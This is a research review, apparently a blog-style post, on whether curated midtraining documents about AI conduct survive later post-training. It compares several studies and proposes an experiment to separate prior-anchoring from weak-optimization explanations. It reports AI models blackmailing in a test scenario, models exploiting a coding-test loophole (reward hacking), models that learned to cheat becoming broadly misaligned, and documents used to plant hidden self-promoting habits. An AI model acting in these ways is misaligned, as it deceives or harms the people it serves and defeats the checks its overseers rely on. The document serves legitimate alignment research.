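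Anthropic's documents also mostly described the assistant by name, whereas OpenAI's described invented systems such as a monitor called Astra. A model might learn how Astra behaves without concluding anything about itself. Using the assistant's name did not completely solve this problem, since Claude models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Stories about other AI characters also helped, so the name was not essential.

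The length of training may also have contributed. OpenAI imitated a full production pipeline for reasoning models, while Anthropic's run used only a subset of its environments, so OpenAI's models probably had more opportunity to change. But more training doesn't necessarily erase the documents' effect if it teaches compatible behaviour. In a separate experiment, Anthropic held the documents at 41 million tokens and increased later alignment fine-tuning from 1,250 examples to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every fine-tuning size.

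### The one scenario in common

Both studies used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and their results on it largely agree. OpenAI's model with aligned documents behaved substantially better than the one without documents, even though its reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. This is arguably better evidence than Anthropic's result that the documents' effect persists, because no later safety training helped maintain the difference.

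However, OpenAI's misaligned documents also reduced blackmail compared with no documents, though by less. Anthropic didn't test misaligned documents, so some of the drop from 65 to 19 percent might have come from training on a lot of text about AI and ethics, regardless of how the AI in it behaved. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain. They wrote many of them to show good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

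Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the other tests. Anthropic focused on scenarios where its models often misbehaved, so they had plenty of room to improve. OpenAI averaged over a wider range of agent tests, and gains on some offset losses on others.

### Washed out or never learned?

If aligned and misaligned documents lead to the same conduct after reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning may have removed a difference that midtraining had created, or midtraining may never have created one outside situations like those in the documents. OpenAI describes its results both ways. In the paper's introduction, it says that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. When discussing the chat tests, however, it attributes the weak effect to how much those tests differ from the documents.

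The second reason fits the results better. The models went through the same reinforcement learning whichever test they later took, and the difference between the effects of aligned and misaligned documents remained on the two-choice questions. Both kinds of document also visibly affected results on two of the chat tests. So reinforcement learning did not erase everything the models had learned in midtraining. Google DeepMind's early models knew the traits but did not act on them, so in their case midtraining never changed the behaviour in question.

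Reinforcement learning can still erase the effect of curated documents on some behaviours. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used documents to teach models one of two motives, then trained them on a task consistent with both. The documents shifted the models' later choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the models reasoned in writing, reinforcement learning weakened the effect only slightly.

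Results may also depend on the model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to limit what a model learns from later harmful training. The method worked on a model with 120 billion parameters, but not reliably on models in the same family with 30 billion or 550 billion.

### A prior that was not benign

*Teaching Claude Why* supports only part of the prior-anchoring explanation. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, what a model learned in pretraining still governs its behaviour in situations that post-training did not cover. But the explanation also assumes that the pretrained prior was mostly benign, and the harmful behaviour they attribute to it in the blackmail scenario undermines that assumption. Chat training may have looked successful partly because people used the models mainly for chat.

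Kutasov and colleagues' evidence for where the blackmail came from is suggestive but not conclusive. The documents reduced blackmail, but that doesn't prove pretraining caused it, because they could have suppressed it whatever its source. They also note that blackmail did not increase during reinforcement learning, even in the version without documents. This makes the harmlessness rewards an unlikely source, but does little to rule out rewards for ability, which that run did not include. OpenAI's run did include those rewards, and blackmail was the only chat test on which behaviour did not improve.

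OpenAI found that documents about harmful AI did not generally make a finished model's conduct worse, which is evidence against the idea that such a model simply imitates the AI systems it has read about. The results don't show that the pretrained prior is unimportant, because all three versions came from one pretrained model and shared everything it had learned before training on the documents, including anything about AI from the web.

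The results also seem to count against weak optimization, because conduct improved on most chat tests as reinforcement learning continued. But a reward for checkable answers has few errors to exploit, so this was not much of a test. Results could differ on longer tasks. Geodesic Research, which produced the documents, thinks reinforcement learning on long tasks may become the most important source of misalignment, and that the damage may be hard to undo.

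Neither study compared models at equal KL divergence, so we can't tell from them whether the documents' effect depends on how far reinforcement learning moved each model. This matters especially for Anthropic's result, because a model that already behaves harmlessly earns most of the harmlessness reward from the start and is under less pressure to change. Its lasting lead could mean that its prior withstood strong optimization, or that it was optimized less.

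## Midtrained motives against small amounts of conflicting training data

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines and colleagues tested midtraining documents against later training that conflicted with them, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did with its own documents. They midtrained models on varying amounts of documents that promoted one of two motives, then fine-tuned the models on examples that favoured either motive or neither. When the examples fitted both motives, the documents largely determined how the models behaved. A small number of examples that favoured the opposite motive greatly weakened that influence.

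### Two motives for the same choice

The model plays a dispatch clerk for a fictional fleet of trading ships. It reads a list of voyages and crews and assigns a crew to each voyage. One motive is to follow a charter with seven rules. Three determine which crews qualify, for example by requiring enough skill for the voyage. The other four break ties, starting with the crew that has had the fewest voyages that year. The charter contains nothing about price. The other motive is to maximize profit by choosing the crew with the lowest total quote.

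The researchers used language models to write two matching sets of documents, such as manuals, incident reports and newspaper articles, one in which AI clerks follow the charter and one in which they maximize profit. They mixed each set with an equal amount of ordinary text and trained base models on each mixture. They trained control models on ordinary text only. All the models then received brief general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 examples of the dispatch task.

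The three main models were Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. Doses ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens of documents, counting repeats. The main dose was 190 million tokens, made up of four passes over about 47.5 million. The documents had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters at any dose up to 50 million tokens.

In an ambiguous example, both motives lead to the same crew, so the model learns how to do the task but not which motive to follow. The test uses cases where the motives lead to different crews. The charter's crew costs about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one on average, so the model can't follow both motives.

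### What 164 examples changed

The table shows GLM-4.5-Air's choices after the main dose. Each cell gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that maximized profit. The rest went to other crews or were unreadable, including 38 percent in the bottom-right cell.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
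| Charter | 90 / 7 | 92 / 5 | 13 / 82 |
| None (control) | 37 / 55 | 77 / 9 | 5 / 92 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 38 / 46 | 0 / 62 |

After training on only ambiguous examples, the models followed their midtrained motives 90 and 92 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the other motive, the rates fell to 13 and 46 percent. The paper calls this a reversal in both directions, but the profit model still slightly preferred profit, by 46 percent to 38.

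This result is less surprising than the figure of 2 percent suggests. The other 8,028 examples contain no evidence about which motive is right, so the 164 examples were all the evidence the model had after midtraining, and they all supported the same motive. The charter model's odds of following the charter rather than maximizing profit fell about 80-fold, which would happen if each of these examples shifted the odds by just 2.7 percent.

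Comparing the midtrained models with the controls also shows that some of the documents' influence survived the conflicting examples. The charter documents raised the odds of a charter choice about 19-fold over the control after ambiguous examples, and about 3-fold after the profit examples. The profit documents raised the odds of a profit choice about 12-fold after ambiguous examples and about 10-fold after the charter examples, so by this measure the profit motive hardly weakened. The log-odds formula predicts this result for the profit motive, because in the formula new evidence moves both models but leaves the distance between them unchanged.

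However, this was the only clear case of resistance. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had the same dose, charter documents gave no protection. After the profit examples, the charter-midtrained model followed the charter 5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the control. After the charter examples, the profit-midtrained model maximized profit 17 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the control.

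### Crossing the documents with the later examples

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment for each model with different combinations of midtraining documents and later examples. The midtraining ranged from a large dose of profit documents to a large dose of charter documents, and the later examples ranged from favouring profit to favouring the charter. In all three models, changing the later examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in the dose of documents did.

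Varying both the amount of charter documents and the later examples can show whether a stronger prior offers more protection. In the 27-billion-parameter model, increasing the charter documents from 5 million to 190 million tokens raised charter choices from 48 to 75 percent after ambiguous examples. With 2 percent profit examples, charter choices were 5 percent at both amounts. An experiment that varied only the documents would have missed that the gain disappears under conflict, while varying only the later examples would have revealed the large effect of a few profit examples without showing whether more documents could have prevented it.

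Increasing the documents from 190 million tokens to 1 billion slightly raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of charter choices under conflict, from 13 to 17 percent.

Most cells in the grids come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. Among the 27-billion-parameter controls, which never saw the documents, charter choices after ambiguous examples ranged from 26 to 43 percent. This noise is too small to explain the fall from 90 to 13 percent in GLM-4.5-Air.

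### Models that knew the charter but did not follow it

The conflicting examples changed the charter model's actions much more than its statements. In conversation, the model trained on 2 percent profit examples was almost the same as the one trained only on ambiguous examples. Both could list the seven rules, cited them when asked how they would choose a crew, and expressed similar support for following rules over making money. A developer who tested the two models only by talking to them would have missed the difference in behavior.

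The conflicting examples also made the charter model more sensitive to price. After ambiguous examples, it followed the charter about equally often regardless of how much more the charter's crew cost, but after the profit examples, it did so much less often as the extra cost grew.

The researchers tried to revive the charter motive in the 27-billion-parameter model with reminders in the prompt. Only including the full list of rules made a significant difference. Telling the model to act as an AI dispatcher, or naming the charter and telling the model to follow it, did not.

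### Reinforcement learning instead of worked examples

The experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning. To test reinforcement learning, the researchers needed a model that could already reason in writing. They midtrained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and added the resulting change in weights to the public instruction-tuned version. They then trained the combined model on ambiguous assignments, where either motive leads to the rewarded answer.

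After supervised fine-tuning, the documents had a 34-point effect. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reduced it to 8 points, and all the models then chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time. The 34-point figure may be too high, because the paper's full results give 40 percent for the charter model and 20 percent for the control in what appears to be the same comparison. If the effect was 20 points, it still shrank by more than half.

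This result is harder to reconcile with the log-odds formula than the effect of the 164 examples is. The reward favoured neither motive, so the formula predicts that the difference between the models should have lasted. The models may have found the right crew more reliably by comparing prices than by applying the charter, though the study did not test this. Reinforcement learning would then have strengthened the more reliable method, much as it made one answer format dominant in the mathematics experiments.

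When the models wrote out their reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning, and 256 steps of training reduced it only slightly. The charter model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but then chose the cheapest one. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

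### Rules that no example demonstrated

Developers want midtraining to influence behaviour in situations that later training doesn't cover, and *Teaching Claude Why* reported some success with this. The dispatch task tests it directly, because the documents described all seven charter rules but two of them never decided the outcome of a later example. One limits how many voyages a crew may make in a week, and the other breaks ties based on how often a crew has been passed over.

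The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that all favoured the charter. On the five demonstrated rules, the control did as well as the charter model, so the documents added nothing. On the two undemonstrated rules, the documents raised correct choices from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both models were still far from reliable on these two rules, even though no example contradicted them.

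The gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked cases of the two rules with general descriptions. In a separate experiment with the 12-billion-parameter model, after ambiguous examples, documents with worked cases raised charter choices from 22 to 65 percent, while documents without any raised them only to 37 percent. The models may therefore have learned more during midtraining from the worked cases than from the documents' account of the motive.

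The result was worse in a second setting, where the researchers midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language, and then fine-tuned them on code that used four of its unusual rules. The models became less likely to use four other rules from the documents. GLM-4.5-Air's use of those rules fell from 75 to 50 percent, and that of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model fell from 48 to 9 percent.

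### Conflicting examples in a test of misbehaviour

Choosing ship crews has little to do with safety, so Baines and colleagues also repeated part of an experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The method in that paper midtrains a model on documents that discuss its developer's specification for how it should behave, then fine-tunes it on examples of that behavior. Baines and colleagues replaced some of those examples with answers that violated the specification, and measured how often the model misbehaved when acting as an agent.

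| Share of opposing examples | Qwen2.5-32B with documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | Not reported |

When 20 percent of the examples were bad, the model with documents misbehaved as often as the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Qwen3-32B, a newer model, did not reach its ordinary rate of misbehavior until 80 percent were bad.

The documents protected the model better here than in most of the dispatch experiments. When 2 percent of the training examples were bad, the documents still cut misbehaviour by about half. But those few examples raised misbehaviour fivefold in the model with documents, even though the other 98 percent demonstrated good conduct, rather than being neutral as in the dispatch task.

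### Evidence that models return to their pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that pretraining is hard to erase and alignment training is easy to undo, because a model trained on a huge body of text tends to spring back towards it. The paper calls this tendency elasticity. If a few examples can override 190 million tokens of documents, that might suggest nearly the opposite, namely that what a model learns before post-training is easy to erase.

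Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. According to their theorem, if pretraining used k times as much data as alignment training, a little further training changes the model's fit to the alignment data faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to k. With k in the thousands or more, further training would undo the effects of alignment long before those of pretraining.

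The theorem provides weak support for this conclusion. It assumes that the model learns all the data at once, so it ignores the order of training. Its sign is also a problem. The paper defines its measure as a constant minus the compressed length and proves that the measure rises. A rise means a shorter compressed length, and so a better fit, but the paper interprets it as a loss of fit. The case for elasticity therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

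Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap varied widely, from 0.2268 against 0.3229 to 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different answers as targets, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

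In their other experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers to users. They then trained the models on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretrained state.

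The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, up to 3 trillion tokens. In the film-review task, the same pattern appeared when the researchers used DPO for the second stage, and when they trained on negative examples before positive ones.

Later work suggests that the return to the pretrained state is incomplete. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model on positive film reviews, reversed the training until its behaviour score was back at the starting level, and then measured the average log-probability per token it gave those reviews. This was −3.000 for a model never trained on the reviews, −2.893 for one trained on them for 128 steps before the reversal, and −2.874 for one trained for 1,024 steps. Longer training left a larger trace, which a pull towards pretraining alone does not explain.

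### Can both results be true?

The two findings are compatible if the amount of data determines how durable a lesson is. The main dose in the dispatch experiments was 190 million tokens, while TinyLlama was pretrained on 3 trillion, about 16,000 times as many. Under the elasticity account, a midtrained motive is closer in data size to alignment training than to pretraining, so it should be easy to undo. Habits that appear throughout trillions of tokens could still be hard to displace.

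But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the model followed the conflicting examples even though the charter documents contained more than a thousand times as many tokens. The examples came last, used the same format as the test and showed the model exactly what to answer. Any of these could matter more than volume.

The dispatch models also did not move back towards a pretrained default. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 37 percent of the time without any documents. Profit examples lowered the charter model's rate from 90 percent to 13, well below that default, and charter examples raised the profit model's rate from 5 percent to 38. A pull towards the default would have moved both models towards 37 percent, whereas these models followed the new examples.

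The same doubt applies to the film-review and safety experiments, because the second stage of training opposed the first. A model's score could fall because the model reverted toward its pretrained behavior or because the new examples lowered the score directly. Further training on unrelated material would help separate these explanations.

Elasticity, if it is real, would show that the pretrained prior lasts, but not that the prior is benign. Ji and colleagues consider the pull back toward the prior dangerous because it undoes safety training. Their reversed experiment suggests that it can also undo bad training, so whether it helps depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

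### How far the dispatch results reach

The fictional setting makes the dispatch experiment easier to interpret, because the models had no earlier associations with the charter. It may also have made midtraining look more effective than it would be on real subjects. *Shallow Beliefs* found that documents introducing new associations could predictably steer what models learned later, but documents that had to override existing associations worked poorly and had unpredictable effects. Documents about honesty or power-seeking would have to compete with everything the model had already read on those subjects.

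Using midtraining in place of full pretraining may bias the result in the opposite direction. A motive learned from one narrow set of documents may be easier to dislodge than one learned from the whole pretraining text. The fragility of the charter motive is therefore good evidence about midtraining on this scale, but much weaker evidence about the pretrained prior that RLHF started from. The general instruction training was also short and included no RLHF.

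The experiment comes close to varying the prior and the strength of optimization independently, but the conflicting examples changed the direction of the later training as well as its strength. They resemble errors in human feedback more than heavier optimization of the same feedback. The weak optimization explanation concerns how strongly developers optimize for a reward, and the number of examples and training steps stayed the same, so a supporter of that explanation can accept the whole result.

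Another run partly separates the two changes. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on a mixture in which 80 percent of the examples were ambiguous, 10 percent favoured the charter and 10 percent favoured profit. Because the conflicting evidence was evenly balanced, a model that only updated its prior odds would have kept its midtrained motive. Instead, most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared for both motives. The models may have learned how often to make each choice rather than which motive lay behind the examples. If so, even unbiased disagreement among human raters could weaken what a model learned before post-training.

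## What the experiments share, where they differ and what a decisive one needs

The table shows what researchers varied in the main experiments, what they kept the same, what else differed, and what happened.

| Experiment | Varied | Kept the same | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | KL penalty | Initial model and proxy reward | Distance moved and reward gained | Gold reward depended only on distance |
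| Liu and colleagues | Reference model in DPO | Starting weights and preference pairs | Each reference's ability, family and best β | A related, stronger reference helped; others had mixed effects |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mathematics data in pretraining | Reinforcement learning for correct answers | Skill in each answer format | One format took over; doubling a dataset changed which |
| Li and colleagues | Share of 4chan text in pretraining | Fine-tuning and DPO | How distinctly models represented toxicity | More toxic base models became less toxic assistants |
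| Tice and colleagues | Writing about AI in pretraining | Fine-tuning and DPO | Ability | Aligned documents helped; so did misaligned ones read throughout |
| OpenAI | Midtraining documents about AI | Reinforcement learning for correct answers | Amount of text about AI safety | Effects lasted on two-choice questions, rarely elsewhere |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about Claude's constitution | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Amount of text about AI and ethics | The improvement lasted |
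| Baines and colleagues | Midtraining documents and later examples | Number of later examples | The examples resembled the test more closely | 164 conflicting examples largely outweighed the documents |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Documents approving of cheating | Reinforcement learning on tasks that allow cheating | Models already linked cheating with bad conduct | Models that learned to cheat still became broadly misaligned |

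### What the results have in common

Changing the data a model was trained on before post-training often changed the finished model, even when the post-training was identical. The effect was sometimes the opposite of what one would expect. Training on toxic forum posts led to a less toxic assistant, and training on documents about misbehaving AI reduced blackmail.

A model's behaviour before training is also a poor guide to when cheating will take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on coding problems that had a loophole. Over 325 runs, they recorded the step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited the loophole. A model that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. The timing for a single starting model also varied widely with the learning rate, the number of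 attempts per problem and the order of the problems. Changing only the order nearly doubled the time before cheating took over.

The effects of curated documents usually shrank when tests were less like the documents or when later training encouraged the opposite behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues used such documents to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that bad behaviour belonged to a special context, then trained it within that context to give risky advice. Outside that context, its misalignment rate on tests of other subjects was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent without the documents. But prompts similar to those used in training brought some of the bad behaviour back.

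Telling the model during the harmful training that it was supposed to give bad advice reduced misalignment on other subjects about as much as the documents did. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the documents made models speak more favourably about cheating but did not prevent broad misalignment, whereas a similar instruction did. In these two studies, a small change to the later training reduced misalignment at least as much as a large body of earlier text.

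### Which results fit which explanation

Prior anchoring fits the results best where later training was neutral or pushed in the same direction as the documents, as in Tice and colleagues' post-training of the aligned-document model, Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the dispatch runs with only ambiguous examples. It also fits the lasting harm from misaligned documents added late.

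Weak optimization fits the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed and the decline that Liu and colleagues found at the lowest KL coefficients, but prior anchoring also predicts both results. Deng and colleagues showed that the training recipe matters when the prior is fixed, but a recipe that leads to cheating sooner may also move the model away from its prior sooner.

Several results fit neither explanation in its simple form. Neither predicts that a more toxic base model would become a less toxic assistant, or that two models with similar mixtures of answer formats would settle on different ones. In the dispatch experiments, evenly balanced examples weakened both motives, even though they favored neither. These results suggest that pretraining affects how easily a model learns from feedback, as well as how it behaves before feedback.

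### Gaps the experiments share

The studies of curated documents about AI matched later training across models. None is known to have compared models at equal KL divergence or equal gain in proxy reward.

Most of the rewards and preferences also came from programs or other models rather than people, so the experiments largely leave out the errors that human raters share.

Curated text can also change more than a model's values. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' aligned-document model scored 4 points below the unfiltered one on average, but the gap was larger on tests of school science (74 versus 85 percent) and physical common sense (55 versus 66 percent). They suggest that a different ordering of the training data may have contributed. Documents about AI safety may also help a model recognize when it is being tested, as OpenAI acknowledges, or make it easier to correct, as 4chan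 text seems to have done.

Training on synthetic documents can make a model worse at telling fact from fiction. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used such documents to give finished assistants hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. The probability that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 percent to 55 percent after this training, and its preferences between pairs of options became about half as decisive. The damage was smaller when the researchers trained the base model on the documents and then transferred the change to the assistant. A model damaged in this way might do worse on a test of conduct even if its values haven't changed.

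### A design that could separate the explanations

The following is a proposal for an experiment that would vary the prior and the strength of optimization independently. It needs at least three base models:

- a benign one, pretrained on ordinary text plus documents in which AI systems behave well;
- a harmful one, whose added documents show AI systems behaving badly in the same situations;
- an ordinary one, whose added documents discuss the same subjects without showing what the AI chose.

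The neutral documents would give all three models the same exposure to the subject. OpenAI's version without documents lacked that exposure. The documents should concern conduct that human raters often misjudge, such as confident fabrication or flattery. If the reward never favours the conduct on which the base models differ, we will learn little from stronger optimization about whether a benign prior protects against a faulty reward.

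Before post-training, the researchers would check that the three models are equally capable. They would also measure how often each recognizes that it is being tested, and how quickly each learns a harmless habit, such as a style of writing, from the same feedback. A base model that learns every habit faster is easier to train in general, so its better conduct would not be evidence about its values.

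One reward model, trained on human comparisons, would score the answers of all three. It should come from a base model unrelated to any of them, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. A larger reward model would not reliably avoid this. When they compared instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, the difference in how the two families favoured "freedom" over "love" generally grew with model size.

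An unrelated reward model may split text into tokens differently from the models being trained, a complication that Malik and colleagues chose to avoid. Razin and colleagues also proved that the reward model that trains one starting model fastest can be slower than others at training a different one. Researchers should therefore repeat at least part of the experiment with a second reward model from another family. For the gold reward, people could rate a sample of answers at each level of optimization, and a larger reward model trained on separate human judgements could score the rest.

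After identical supervised fine-tuning, each model would be trained with reinforcement learning at several KL coefficients, including zero. The runs with no KL penalty should continue until the gold reward has clearly fallen, with checkpoints saved along the way. The researchers could then compare the three models at equal KL divergence from their own reference models, and again at equal gain in proxy reward. They should also report each model's total divergence from its base model, including the part from supervised fine-tuning.

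The tests of behavior should not resemble the documents. They should use open conversations, short tool-use tasks, and subjects the documents never mention. Tests closer to the documents are still useful for checking that each base model learned what it was meant to learn.

Every condition needs several runs. Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict when cheating would take over in five more, and the predicted median was off by 24 percent on average. Rankings of eight recipes based on different sets of five runs agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.67. Averages can hide the runs that go wrong, so the researchers should publish the results of every run. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports individual runs, some of which overoptimized so strongly that the tested methods could not recover them.

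### What each explanation predicts

The researchers should write down in advance what each explanation predicts about the three bases.

| Explanation | Light optimization | Optimization past the peak in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prior anchoring | The bases behave very differently | All may get worse, but the differences last |
| Weak optimization | The bases behave almost equally well | All get worse at about the same gain in proxy reward |
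| The prior matters up to a limit | The bases behave very differently | The differences close as all behave badly |
| Training amplifies the prior | The bases differ slightly | The differences grow |
| The feedback was good enough | All improve where the reward is accurate | All stay good where the reward is accurate |
| Harmful text makes correction easier | The harmful base starts out worse | The harmful base ends up better on conduct that the reward penalizes |

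The third row is an interaction, meaning the effect of the prior depends on the level of optimization. Neither a sweep of optimization levels on one model nor a comparison of several models at one level can detect it. This result would also matter most to developers, because it would show how much optimization a better prior can withstand.

However, a gap that changes between levels does not by itself establish an interaction. In the earlier example of two bases that fabricate 1 and 10 percent of the time, the ratio between their odds of fabricating started at 11 and fell to about 4 when both had moved 0.08 nats. The same formula gives a ratio of 14 when both have moved 2 nats. The gap shrinks and then grows even though the formula is the same for both priors.

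The researchers should therefore use samples from the models before reinforcement learning to calculate the gap the formula predicts at each level, then look for departures from it. They could agree, for example, that training has worn away the prior if the ratio of the odds is less than half the predicted value at every level past the peak. The tests would have to be hard enough to keep misconduct rates away from 0 and 100 percent, where small errors in the rates make the odds unreliable.

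### What it would cost

Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 hours to train each 6.9-billion-parameter model, which would cost $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. Pretraining three bases three times each would take about 180,000 hours and cost about $315,000, not counting reinforcement learning and human ratings. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is stable across random seeds. If that holds for conduct as well as ability, two runs of each base might be enough.

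Reinforcement learning would probably take much less compute than pretraining. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took about 9,000 hours on A100s, an older chip, or about 28 hours each. Nine pretrained models, four KL coefficients and five repeats would make 180 runs. Even if each run took four times as long as theirs, the total would be about 20,000 hours, the same as a single pretraining run. Runs that continue far past the peak could take longer.

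Adding the documents late would save most of the pretraining compute. Three of the models Tice and colleagues released share the same pretraining and midtraining, and two of them were then trained on another billion tokens that included aligned or misaligned documents.

| Model | Misaligned answers before post-training | Average ability score after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned documents in a final stage | 1% | 47% |
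| Unfiltered | 45% | 49% |
| Misaligned documents in a final stage | 74% | 49% |

These models give very different answers but differ only slightly in ability, which is close to what the design requires. A fair comparison would give the unfiltered model another billion tokens of neutral text. Documents added late also had different effects from documents spread throughout pretraining, so results from these models might not hold for a prior formed over all of pretraining.

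Nutter and colleagues take the change in weights between a base model and its finished assistant and apply it to another model, which they call grafting. This could extend the experiment to larger models without repeating their post-training, and they tested it on models with up to 284 billion parameters. Grafting assumes that post-training would have changed the weights in the same way whatever documents the model had read, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test. Grafted models could therefore serve as starting points for new reinforcement learning, but they cannot show how the earlier post-training would have affected each prior.

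### A cheaper first step

Researchers could start with best-of-n sampling on the released models, using the same reward model for all of them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a template. It sampled up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts (a KL divergence of about 5 nats), chose the best according to each of three proxy reward models, and scored the chosen answers with a gold reward model. The answers chosen with the standard proxy had the highest proxy scores of the three sets but the lowest gold scores.

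For this comparison, each released model would answer the same prompts, and the researchers would measure gold reward and misconduct among the chosen answers as n increases. They would need only one set of 405 answers per prompt, because a formula used by Gao and colleagues can estimate the results for every smaller n from that set. The original two-choice questions would not work, since a model can give only two answers to them. Some prompts could come from the open-ended version that O'Brien and colleagues used, and others could be ordinary requests unrelated to the documents. Sampling and scoring would need no training and would probably take a few days on one or two GPUs.

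The results would show whether differences between the priors survive light selection by the same reward. They would also show, before any new pretraining, whether the reward model ever scores misconduct above other behavior. If it doesn't, the full experiment needs a different reward model or different documents.

Best-of-n sampling cannot show what happens under strong optimization, and 405 samples may not be enough to reach the point where gold reward falls. Because it leaves the weights unchanged, it also cannot show whether training overwrites a prior, amplifies it or carries new behaviour over to other prompts. It would have missed the benefit of the 4chan text, which appeared only after training or steering. Finding no difference between the released models would therefore not rule out an effect of pretraining, and a large difference might still disappear under reinforcement learning.
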